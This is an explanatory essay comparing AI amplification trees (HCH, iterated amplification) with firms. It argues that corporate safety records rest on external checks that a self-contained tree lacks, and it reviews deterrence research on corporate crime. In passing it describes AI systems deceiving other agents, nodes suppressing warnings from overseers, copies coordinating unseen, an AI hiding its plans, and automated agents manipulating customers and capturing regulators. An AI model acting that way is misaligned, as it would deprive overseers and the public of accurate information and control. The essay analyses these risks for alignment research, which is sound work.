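# External checks on firms and their absence from self-contained amplification trees

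## Amplification trees and why they are compared with firms

In an amplification tree, a reasoner answers a question by splitting it into parts and handing them to copies of itself, which may do the same. Each copy, called a node, works briefly on one question and passes its answer back up. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, proposed such trees in the 2010s to supervise AI on work too large or too hard for one person to judge.

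There was no large tree to study when the proposal appeared, so people arguing about it compared it to companies and government departments. Critics cite the dysfunction of bureaucracies, and supporters cite how much a company can do that its founder could not do alone. The comparison is harder to apply to safety, because courts, regulators, competitors, auditors, employees and the press all restrain what firms do, and a tree has none of these inside it. If firms behave tolerably well mainly because of those restraints, their record is a poor guide to how a structure without them would behave.

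### HCH, the idealized tree

Paul Christiano, who went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI, described the purest version in January 2016. Imagine a person, Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine to hand. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. As a definition:

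HCH(Q) = the answer Hugh gives to question Q when Hugh may put further questions to HCH.

The definition refers to itself, like a recursive computer program, and it produces answers only if the questions get smaller at each level until a copy can answer without help.

Christiano offered HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment, meaning roughly what that person would conclude after thinking for far longer than anyone can. He acknowledged its problems, including that a more cautious Hugh, the person in HCH, makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect what Hugh wants.

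### Iterated amplification and distillation

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it needs an unlimited supply of perfect copies. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that gradually approaches HCH.

The method is meant for tasks where good feedback is scarce. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but a city may wait ten years to learn whether its transit plan was good. Quicker measures, such as reported user satisfaction, stop tracking the real goal once a system optimizes hard for them, because manipulating users may then score higher than serving them. Christiano and colleagues instead let a human expert, H, call on several copies of the current model, X. H splits the question into parts, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers.

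Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The questions below are theirs; the answers are illustrative.

| Node | Question | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Which design is more useful? | A is faster in the center. B reaches two outer districts that have no service now. |
| Copy 2 | Which design costs less in total? | A. B costs about 15 percent more over thirty years. |
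| Copy 3 | What could go wrong with each? | A needs a tunnel through poorly surveyed ground. B has no comparable problem. |
| Root | Which design is better? | B, if the city will pay more to reach the outer districts. |

The root receives a few sentences and no cost tables. It still has to decide how much money service to the outer districts is worth, and the hope is that the model learns to make such value judgments from how the person combines answers. Each copy can also split its own question. The cost node might split its question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the construction node might add a sub-question about what comparable projects have cost. With three sub-questions per node, a tree with ten levels below the root has 88,573 nodes.

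Running all of them for every question would be far too expensive. Distillation gets around this by training a faster model to imitate what the whole tree would answer. In the 2018 paper four processes run side by side:

1. The person answers sample questions with help from X, and the system records each sub-question, each sub-answer and the final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict the person's choices: what to ask next, and what to conclude.
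3. H′ then takes the person's place and, with help from X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains to give those answers directly, with no splitting.

At first X answers at random, so the person works alone on questions that are easy enough. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to copy those answers too, and the cycle repeats. Each round splits questions only one layer deep, but the tree still gets deeper because X's answers already stand in for the smaller trees of earlier rounds. If everything works, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

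The finished model does not contain the tree. Christiano and colleagues regard the tree as an artifact of training and expect the model to reach its answers in some other way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. This flexibility makes the method more practical, but it also leaves an inspector with no messages between nodes to read.

The evidence in 2018 was modest. The researchers tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the person's place. In one problem, X had to work out where an item lands after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. The program's advice was, in effect, to find where the item lands after half the repetitions, then continue from there. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, where ordinary training needed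 tens of millions of solved examples, though each question took about twice the computation. The researchers acknowledged that these experiments did not test whether people can split messy real problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account published the same month, called the idea very early and stated its assumption that a person can break any piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest ones, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

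In 2026 iterated amplification remains one proposal within scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it alongside debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) still describes scalable oversight as a leading candidate for training AI agents on work that is hard to supervise, but predicts that it will face new difficulties there. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized an interview in which Christiano gave no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

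### Organizations as evidence

Human organizations are the only large systems of limited reasoners that people have observed over long periods. Like the root of an amplification tree, the head of a large firm acts on summaries from subordinates who know things the head does not. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* treats running a company as a special case of amplification, because hiring a team is one way of amplifying a person. A company pursues its stated objectives through employees who only partly share them and whom it supervises indirectly, through middle managers. On this view, an employee who destroys documentation to become irreplaceable is a real-life misaligned component. The essay proposes, as a test, that a scheme for aligning the parts of an AI system should also work on a company's employees. If it does not, there should be a clear reason why.

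One commenter on the essay objected that modeling an AI as a group of people invites anthropomorphism. Two algorithms may behave quite differently, and a model that represents both as the same group of people must be wrong about at least one. The commenter made an exception for amplification because it trains models to imitate humans. This is the main reason the comparison with organizations suits amplification trees better than other AI designs, and it holds only to the extent that the imitation is accurate. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many applications would replace imitation with training for reward, which would make the nodes less like people and weaken the comparison.

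They used the comparison to support their key assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy, by pointing out that organizations often do much better than individuals. They also expected copies to be easier to coordinate than staff. The collaboration can be inefficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one. The copies can work one after another where a human team would have to work in parallel. And because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences.

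John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws the opposite lesson. In deliberately one-sided terms, Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail as real bureaucracies do. Wentworth argues that most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so filling a tree with well-meaning people would not solve the problem. Clean ways of dividing a problem are scarce, and people are bad at finding new ones and at recognizing good answers in fields they do not know. If the person at the root cannot tell an expert from a convincing fraud, delegating does not help, because that person also cannot tell which advisers can.

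Wentworth cites an experiment by Ought, a research organization, in which participants worked on a programming puzzle in relay. Each had about five minutes and left notes for the next. By one participant's account, people spent their turns catching up on the notes and repeating earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. The result is evidence against a chain of workers who each have only a short turn, but weaker evidence against a tree whose nodes follow a procedure worked out beforehand. At least one researcher who had predicted the difficulty also thought a better protocol would have helped considerably.

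Others reply that teams plainly outperform individuals, or companies would stop hiring. Wentworth answers that a hundred people bring a hundred times the working hours, and that the relevant test for a tree is whether they succeed when nobody does a large share of the work. Another reply is that identical nodes would have less politics, and that a designer who finds a good procedure for one node has found it for all, whereas a firm has to train every employee. Trees could also be much larger than firms. A hundred rounds of training with two sub-questions per node would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, and a structure that large may be able to use strategies that no bureaucracy can. Wentworth accepts the point about procedures but not the one about scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

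The underlying disagreement is about why large organizations waste so much effort. Economic models of the firm mostly attribute the waste to people having different interests, and most of it disappears if everyone in the model wants the same thing. Wentworth thinks these models overlook that prices and credit for good work also carry information about what is worth doing, which a group needs even when its members share a goal. Each side therefore applies only part of the record of organizations to the tree. Which parts should apply depends on how much of what organizations do comes from their members being different people with different aims, and how much comes from each member seeing only a small piece of the work.

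### Capability and safety

Most of this exchange is about whether a tree could answer hard questions well, which is a separate issue from whether it would be safe. A tree that admitted defeat on every hard question would be useless but do little harm, while one that produced an otherwise excellent transit plan with a hidden, ruinous defect would be capable enough to be dangerous. Christiano's remark about the guarded Hugh already implies that a tree could have capability without safety, or the reverse.

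In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the safety of a system Christiano had described to him, in which people who each live for a single day route questions to one another and nobody understands the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who handles Chinese text by following rules, without understanding it. He argued that if good people operate a machine that none of them understands, their goodness does not carry over to what the machine does.

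Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but thought the danger came from specific optimization pressures. Yudkowsky's essay also questions whether agents who need their whole day to get as far as algebra could ever invent an advanced method for training neural networks. This doubt about capability is easy to confuse with the worry about the bureaucracy, but a convincing answer to it would not reduce that worry and might increase it, because the nodes of a tree that can do such work understand even less of what they are jointly doing.

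Evidence from organizations also divides into capability and safety. The evidence on capability is what groups produce compared with individuals and how much they lose to poor coordination. The evidence on safety is how often, and how badly, organizations of a given kind have caused serious harm. Poor coordination arises largely within the organization, but a safety record also reflects external checks, which are restraints by parties that the organization does not control. According to one reply to Wentworth, the outside world forces rules on large organizations that small teams can ignore, but it would presumably not force them on a tree, so a tree might escape some of what makes bureaucracies slow. Some of the rules that slow firms down also exist to stop them from hurting people, and a tree that escaped those rules would lose that protection too.

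## What makes a check external, and the argument from its absence

Some of the restraints on a firm would survive a move into a tree, and some would not. A factory's safety committee has a rough counterpart there, because some nodes can review the work of others. A government factory inspector has none. An external check, in this sense, is a restraint that meets four conditions:

1. **Independence.** The checked body does not appoint, pay, direct or dismiss the party that does the checking.
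2. **Access.** That party can find out what the body does, soon enough to act on it and well enough to prove it.
3. **Power.** It can impose a cost on the body or stop it.
4. **Reach.** The cost falls on the people who make the decisions.

Suppose a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river because a manager put off a repair. A state inspector meets all four conditions if the state pays the inspector's salary, the law lets the inspector sample the water without notice and fine or close the plant, and the manager loses a bonus or a job as a result. If the fine falls on shareholders after that manager has retired, the next manager has little reason to behave differently.

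All four conditions come in degrees, and a weakness in one can cancel strength in the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, distinguish facts that outsiders cannot observe from facts that they can observe but cannot prove to whoever enforces an agreement. An inspector who smells a solvent leak but has no sample can do little about it. They also borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to decide in practice. A regulator with broad legal powers but no information has only formal authority. Speed matters too. Governments are slow, but they can keep up with large companies partly because those companies also react slowly.

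### Hard cases

Many real restraints meet some of the conditions and fail others.

| Restraint | Independence | Access | Power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance office | No | Often better than any outsider's | Only with management's backing | Only if management allows it |
| Auditor whose client pays | Partial | Good, within what the client shows | Can refuse to approve the accounts | Sometimes |
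| Employee who goes to the press | Partial | Good | None alone | Through readers, customers and prosecutors |
| Node that reviews another node | No | Only what it receives | Only if the node above accepts its verdict | No |

Companies set up compliance offices to make sure their staff obey the law. A compliance office may know more about the company than any regulator will, but it is an internal check because the company's executives hire the office's staff, set its budget and can overrule it. It can still support an external check where the law requires it to report violations, because its reports give an independent regulator information from inside the company.

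The paid auditor is harder to classify. The client does not run the audit firm, and an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts can seriously damage the client. But a client that can take its business elsewhere next year has influence over the auditor, even if the auditor is legally independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme in which factories no longer chose and paid them.

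An employee who goes to a newspaper works inside the firm, depends on it for a salary, and has the information, but cannot penalize the firm much alone. The newspaper can publish, customers can leave, and prosecutors can open a case, and the firm controls none of them. The external check is this whole chain, which can begin with an insider if the insider has someone outside to tell. In a self-contained amplification tree, a node that detects a problem can report it only to the node above, which may omit the warning from its own summary.

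Of the four, the reviewing node most clearly fails as an external check. The tree's procedure creates it and determines what it sees and what happens to its verdict. It may also lack relevant information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that delegation from one language model to another leaves the delegating model less informed than the one doing the work, much as delegation from a person to a model does, and cites evidence that some models will deceive other agents as well as humans. Unless the developer later uses the verdict in training, it has no consequences for the node under review, which answers its one question and stops running whether the answer passes or fails.

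Whether a check is external depends on who controls it, but how good it is also depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes from those it checks. A copy is likely to miss the same mistakes as the node it reviews. A different model is less likely to, but the tree still controls the check if the node above can ignore the verdict. A government inspector who trained alongside the plant's engineers may share their blind spots, even though the inspector owes them nothing.

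### Courts and the inside of a firm

Even firms contain a large area that courts leave alone. The economist Oliver Williamson points out in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?* (2005) that the law that applies depends on whether a company makes a part itself or buys it from somebody else.

A carmaker can sue a separate company that supplies it with late and faulty gearboxes, and courts routinely hear such disputes over prices, delays and quality. But a court will refuse to hear the complaint if the carmaker's own gearbox division made them, even when the technical facts are identical. Williamson calls this the law of forbearance. Head office settles the matter, and the losing division cannot appeal to anyone else, because "hierarchy is its own court of ultimate appeal". To keep order without courts, firms use more internal rules, accounting and auditing than markets do.

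In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) examines what happens to promises inside a firm, using the example of a manufacturer that buys its supplier. The manufacturer promises to let the supplier run as before and keep its own earnings, to intervene only when doing so brings a net gain, and to report and share those gains honestly. The supplier promises to take good care of machines it no longer owns. None of these promises is self-enforcing. The manufacturer now controls the accounts and can, within limits, set depreciation and internal prices to shift the supplier's earnings to itself. Neglect of the machines is discovered late and is hard to prove. Williamson argues that all of these promises will erode unless an arbiter who costs nothing knows everything the two sides know.

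This is a theoretical argument, though Williamson adds that business people and their lawyers often sense the problem and allow for it. By 2006, researchers had published more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory, and the results broadly support it. But those tests examine which activities companies bring in-house, not how much harm companies do.

Forbearance makes the inside of a firm more like a tree than a simple contrast suggests. A division let down by another can turn only to head office, just as a node given a bad answer by another can turn only to a node higher up. How well divisions work together is therefore some evidence of how reasoners cooperate without a court between them. But courts do hear outsiders' claims against the firm as a whole, and some claims from inside it, such as an employee's suit over unpaid wages. So head office, unlike the root of a self-contained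 tree, settles disputes knowing that it may have to answer for the result.

Williamson's cases also involve parties who each want more of the money. He thinks that even most people keep their word most of the time without working out whether doing so benefits them, and that trouble comes in exceptional, high-stakes disputes. Nodes that share an aim and keep no earnings would have less to fight over. They would need a court more as a source of rules than as a judge of disputes.

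### Courts and customs as a source of rules

A complete contract would set out what each side must do in every possible situation. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, people do not write such contracts because they cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and an enforcer could not verify some of the facts. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, at a price of $200, omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn up rotten. Courts and customs fill such gaps, so people can rely on incomplete contracts.

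Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract to the reward that a designer gives an AI system. In their main example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The reward doesn't cover vases, so if a vase is in the way, the robot ignores it and may well knock it over. A person hired on the same terms walks around the vase, because law and custom in effect add the missing clause to the contract. The person knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed as well.

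The content of that clause varies with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building one community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The machine would instead need to be able to work out what a given community would condemn. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem must draw on norms from outside the reward that designers write for a particular application.

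Each sub-question in an amplification tree is an incomplete instruction of the same kind. A node asked to find the cheaper of two transit designs may not be warned against savings that depend on dangerous working conditions. A decent person would probably mention the danger anyway, and a node that imitates such a person might too. The nodes can therefore reproduce some of the effects of courts and customs, even though no court has access to the tree.

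Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a way to do this deliberately. External penalties look difficult to transfer to AI, but people also internalize penalties as guilt and shame. Adam Smith described a capacity to view one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system could have something similar. It would count an action as a loss whenever it predicted that a human community would judge the action wrong.

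Such a spectator is an internal check, however well it predicts, and it cannot settle a doubtful case as a court can. A person who cannot tell whether a rule applies can ask a lawyer and eventually a judge, whereas a node can only consult more copies that have the same doubt. People's sense of what others will condemn also stays accurate partly because others sometimes condemn them, and nodes in a self-contained tree get no such correction while they work.

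### The argument from absence

With these pieces in place, the argument against judging a tree by the safety record of firms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The safety record of firms depends heavily on external checks.
2. A self-contained tree has no external checks.
3. The tree contains pressures of the kind that external checks would have to restrain.
4. So the safety record of firms is weak evidence about the safety of the tree.

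A self-contained tree has no external checks by definition, because only other nodes check its nodes while it works. Whether anybody would build one is a separate question. The argument needs the premise about pressures because a missing check does no harm where nothing needs checking. A pocket calculator, for example, needs no regulator. The conclusion is only about evidence, so someone who accepts it can still believe that the tree is safe, but will need a better reason than the tolerable behavior of companies.

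The case that firms depend on external checks comes partly from alignment researchers who reject the slogan that corporations are already superintelligences. They point out that a corporation has to deal with other corporations of its size, larger alliances of corporations, governments, a public with opinions, and trading partners that it needs. All of these consist of people who think as fast as the corporation's own people and are at least as intelligent. Much of the pressure also falls on directors and managers personally. An executive who had a rival murdered could go to prison even if the company profited, and much of the profit would go to other people.

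These researchers were considering a single AI system that might escape such pressures by becoming far more capable than the humans around it. A self-contained tree escapes them because its nodes have no dealings with anyone outside. The researchers describe the outside pressures on a corporation without estimating how much harm they prevent, and they think that firms also have some internal limits. The premise that firms depend *heavily* on outside checks therefore needs separate evidence.

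### Hanson's case for law and competition

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks outside checks matter a great deal, and they make him hopeful about AI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that economists see the threat of punishment and social disapproval, rather than ingrained morality, as the main reason people so rarely break the law or seize each other's property. Hanson expects similar forces to keep AI in order. Suppliers monitor and test their systems closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment the systems cause. Competition pushes them to offer customers systems that behave lawfully. Hanson thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which seldom threaten the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more than the organization responsible, he would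 extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

Hanson's earlier essay *Prefer Law to Values* compares choosing which robots to build with choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree cares more about whether the locals respect property and keep the peace than about how they answer surveys on values. Hanson argues that what robots want matters much less if robots and humans share a law that both accept.

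Hanson's external checks apply to the companies that supply AI. A developer that expects to be held liable for its tree's mistakes has a reason to inspect the tree, and a tree under inspection is no longer self-contained. The checks are much weaker between the nodes, because the law that Hanson admires governs parties who own something they could lose, and a node owns nothing.

AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems...* raises a different objection, that lawsuits and competition constrain manufacturers only while their robots remain subject to the law. If a household robot stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher, the family can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand, and manufacturers gradually learn to build safer robots. The family could do neither if robots had disabled the courts and the army. Hanson considers such a takeover unlikely because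 he expects AI to advance in many small steps spread across many developers, so no system gets far ahead of the rest.

Liability also comes after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Hanson answers that near misses, such as an AI system's failed attempt to hide its plans, should be much more common than the disasters they resemble, and that courts could act on those. For a tree, this requires somebody outside who can recognize a near miss. When one node catches another's dangerous answer, people outside the tree may never learn of it.

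### The dispute over agents

Hanson and Christiano have debated a related point. Christiano describes a future in which automated companies and police forces pursue whatever is easy to measure. Profits rise because companies manipulate customers and capture regulators, and complaints about crime fall because the police create a false sense of security. People gradually lose influence over where society is going. In that future, external checks still formally exist but no longer have the access or independence to work.

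Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, appeals to economic research on agents, people paid to act for someone else, the principal. Agents can earn extra, called agency rents, when the principal cannot see everything they know and do. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents tend to be modest. Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ministers, and Hanson suspects the child does better.

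According to the same essay, agents are harder to control when the principal and other agents cannot see their actions, and when they can easily coordinate. Both conditions are a concern in a tree, where a node sees little more than summaries from the nodes below it, and copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. Agents are also harder to control when they are unique, but any copy in a tree can replace any other.

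An incentive contract also needs somebody to enforce it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define the ideal contract between principal and agent as enforceable, meaning that a court or private parties are ready to penalize a breach. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, treats whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents as a separate question, and thinks that nobody can count on them to do so. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the exchange in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and regard economists' models as a useful test of a scenario if the models capture its relevant features. For a self-contained tree, those features include the absence of an outside enforcer.

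Legal scholars have since taken up the comparison with agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines the economic theory of agency with the common law of agency and considers both well suited to many of the problems AI agents raise. The agents Kolt discusses browse the web and work as personal assistants, so they have users and suppliers whom a court can reach.

### The reversed argument

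The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Wentworth about the rules that the outside world forces on large organizations, and counted the absence of such rules as an advantage for the tree. Shah's examples of escaping them include startups that get away with breaking the law and the theory that the US Congress legislates more easily when the public is not paying attention. If Shah is right, the failures of bureaucracies make a tree's prospects look worse than they are.

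Somebody asked whether developers would impose similar burdens themselves, for instance by requiring each part of a system to keep its reasoning visible. Shah was unsure whether requiring visible reasoning would be a bad rule of this kind, but mostly doubted that developers' feedback on the reasoning would be bad in the same way. Outsiders force bad rules on bureaucracies because they pay little attention to the effects, whereas developers would presumably pay a lot of attention to the feedback they give a model. If that is right, bad rules are a problem of poor access to information, and a better-informed outsider would do less damage.

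Shah's argument and the argument from absence both rest on the premise that outsiders have a large influence on what big organizations do. Shah concludes from this that a tree may perform better than a bureaucracy, while the argument from absence is that a tree may behave less safely than a firm. Both can be true of the same tree, just as a startup that breaks the law can get more done and be more dangerous as a result.

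### How much a good record can show

A short calculation gives a sense of how the strength of outside checks affects the value of a record. All of its numbers are illustrative. Take two hypotheses about the internal structure of a firm:

- **S:** the structure is safe alone.
- **C:** only outside checks keep it safe.

Start with even odds. Suppose that under strong outside checks a firm has a 0.95 chance of a good safety record if S is true and a 0.80 chance if C is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of S once the record turns out to be good:

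P(S | good record) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

A good record raises belief in S from 50 percent to 54 percent. The table repeats the calculation for weaker checks and adds the result for a bad record.

| Outside checks | Chance of a good record if S | Chance of a good record if C | Belief in S after a good record | Belief in S after a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
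| Strong | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% | 8% |
| None | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% | 5% |

A good record is stronger evidence about a firm's internal structure when the external checks on the firm were weaker. Under strong checks, sound and unsound firms both mostly behave well, so their records look much alike. The calculation doesn't require assuming that firms depend heavily on external checks. It starts at even odds on whether they do, and under strong checks the record still provides almost no evidence either way.

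Under strong checks, a bad record moves belief by 30 percentage points and a good one by 4. A disaster at a well-regulated company is therefore better evidence about a tree than decades of good conduct there, as long as the cause would also be present in a tree. Fraud by a manager who wanted a bonus may not meet that condition.

The forecast for a tree assumes that it has the same internal structure as the firm but no outside checks, so its chance of a good record is 0.95 if S is true and 0.10 if C is true. Before any evidence from firms, that averages to about 53 percent. After a firm's good record under strong checks, it rises to 56 percent. The firm's own chance of another good record, with its checks still in place, is 88 percent. Using that figure for the tree would overstate the tree's chance by about 32 percentage points.

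There are millions of firms, so evidence can accumulate across them. If S or C were true of all firms alike, ten good records under strong checks would raise belief in S to 85 percent, provided that the records were independent of one another. But firms in the same country share courts, regulators and newspapers. If the 0.80 mostly reflects whether those institutions work, unsound firms will tend to behave well or badly together, and the tenth good record will add little evidence beyond the first.

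Organizations that faced few outside checks look like the best evidence, then, but their records are also the least reliable, because the courts, auditors and reporters who restrain harm are often the people who document it. Suppose that with no outside checks, half of all bad records look good to later observers because nobody documented the harm. The chance of an apparently good record is then 0.975 if S is true and 0.55 if C is true, so finding one raises belief in S to 64 percent instead of 90 percent.

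## Courts and regulators: how far penalties and inspections restrain firms

Researchers have studied law more than any other external check on firms, so it offers the best test of whether firms' safety record depends heavily on such checks. They can measure the effect of sending more inspectors or raising a fine, but a comparison with a self-contained tree requires knowing what the same firms would do with no law at all, which is hard to measure.

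### Becker's model of deterrence

Most research on deterrence starts from a model by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In his model, lawbreakers have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

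For a firm that weighs only money, the model reduces to one condition. If G is the gain from an offense, p the detection probability and F the penalty, the law deters the firm when

p × F > G.

Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping safety work and has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, which is close to one estimate for fraud at large American companies. To deter it, the total penalty must exceed $30 million. That total includes everything the company loses if it is caught, so if a court already takes back the $10 million, the fine on top must exceed $20 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the total must exceed $100 million. If there is no chance of detection, as with a self-contained tree while it is working, no penalty is large enough.

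In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reports that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction matters more. He also asks how many offenses a society should tolerate, because police and courts cost money. On this view, even ideal enforcement would not deter all harm.

The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but an individual manager usually makes the choice. If the manager who skips the safety work collects a $500,000 bonus and the company pays any fine, a $40 million penalty should deter the company but costs the manager nothing. With a one-in-three chance of detection, deterring the manager would take a personal loss of more than $1.5 million if caught. Personal fines, disqualification and prison can impose a loss that large.

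The condition also leaves out reputation, unless F includes the customers, lenders and recruits a firm loses after a scandal. It leaves out managers who never make the calculation, either because they would obey the law anyway or because the risk does not occur to them.

Criminologists long expected corporations to be among the easiest offenders to deter, because they weigh costs against profits and their executives have a lot to lose. Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, writes that corporations respond less to legal threats than the classic model predicts. Yeager takes up an irony that the legal scholar Christopher Stone described in 1975. Because individual consciences often count for little inside a complex organization, legal control matters more there than it does for ordinary crime, but the same complexity makes control harder. If Stone was right about consciences,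 they could count for even less in an amplification tree, where each node sees a smaller piece of the work than most employees do.

### Reviews of the evidence

The most thorough review is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), from the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending. They grouped the studies by type of measure, by whether they examined individuals, companies or regions, and by whether they followed them over time, then averaged the results within each group.

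Of the 25 averages that could be calculated, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only 4 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The table gives the main results for companies, all from studies that collected data at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

| Measure | Studies | Type of average | Average effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
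| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | 6 | Correlation | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A "difference" is the gap between two groups of firms, measured in standard deviations, while a "correlation" relates the amount of enforcement to the amount of offending. The two scales are not interchangeable. Regulatory policy includes the number of inspections and an agency's budget.

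The two results for regulatory policy conflict. Firms under stricter regulation offended much less in the eight studies that compared groups, but the 18 correlations link stricter regulation to slightly more offending. Simpson and colleagues speculate that regulation may provoke defiance beyond some point. A more mundane explanation is that inspectors tend to visit the worst plants and find more violations where they look harder, so inspections can appear to cause the offenses they uncover. Consistent with this, Simpson and colleagues generally found weaker deterrence in official records, which contain only discovered offenses, than in firms' and managers' own reports.

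Combined measures did better, with a small, significant effect on both individuals and companies. For companies, the effect held for both financial and environmental offenses. But the correlation for companies was 0.114, which accounts for only about 1.3 percent of the variation in offending between them, and it comes from six studies. Older studies usually showed more deterrence than newer ones, and studies of punishment showed more when they lacked statistical controls, so better research might shrink the effect further. Simpson and colleagues called their overall findings inconclusive.

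Two years later, four of the same researchers published a second analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so consistently across types of study. Combined measures worked consistently for both individuals and companies. The researchers recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, as part of a mixture of interventions. The second analysis may deserve less weight than the first, because the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second.

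Newer work has not clarified much. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on compliance, concludes that passing new laws has no effect by itself and that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently. Fines seem to work only when very high, and then only briefly. Regulatory sanctions appear to deter individuals but have "wildly inconsistent" effects on corporations. The chapter relies heavily on an earlier meta-analysis, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

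Results like these are easy to overinterpret. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an entry in a US Justice Department catalog of programs, rates the whole practice "Ineffective". The rating uses the company-level averages for laws, punitive sanctions (ten studies) and regulatory policy (18 studies). It omits the eight studies in which regulation worked and the six on combined measures. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that there is no effect. The range for punitive sanctions in the ten studies extends to 0.18, a larger effect than the average for combined measures.

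### Braithwaite on detection and harm

The criminologist John Braithwaite developed the idea of responsive regulation, in which regulators use measures ranging from persuasion to punishment. Replying to the 2016 analysis in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), he found its conclusions credible within the limits of the data. He thought inspections were especially important because they deter by detecting offenses. The finding on combined measures did not settle which mixture works or how to balance punishment with persuasion.

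Schell-Busey and colleagues wanted more consistent measures of corporate crime. Braithwaite disagreed, because policymakers care about workplace safety laws as a way to reduce deaths, diseases and injuries. A firm could reduce its recorded violations by improving its paperwork without making anyone safer. Studies of inspections and accident rates are therefore relevant even if they don't measure crime, and accident rates are closer to what a safety record is meant to show.

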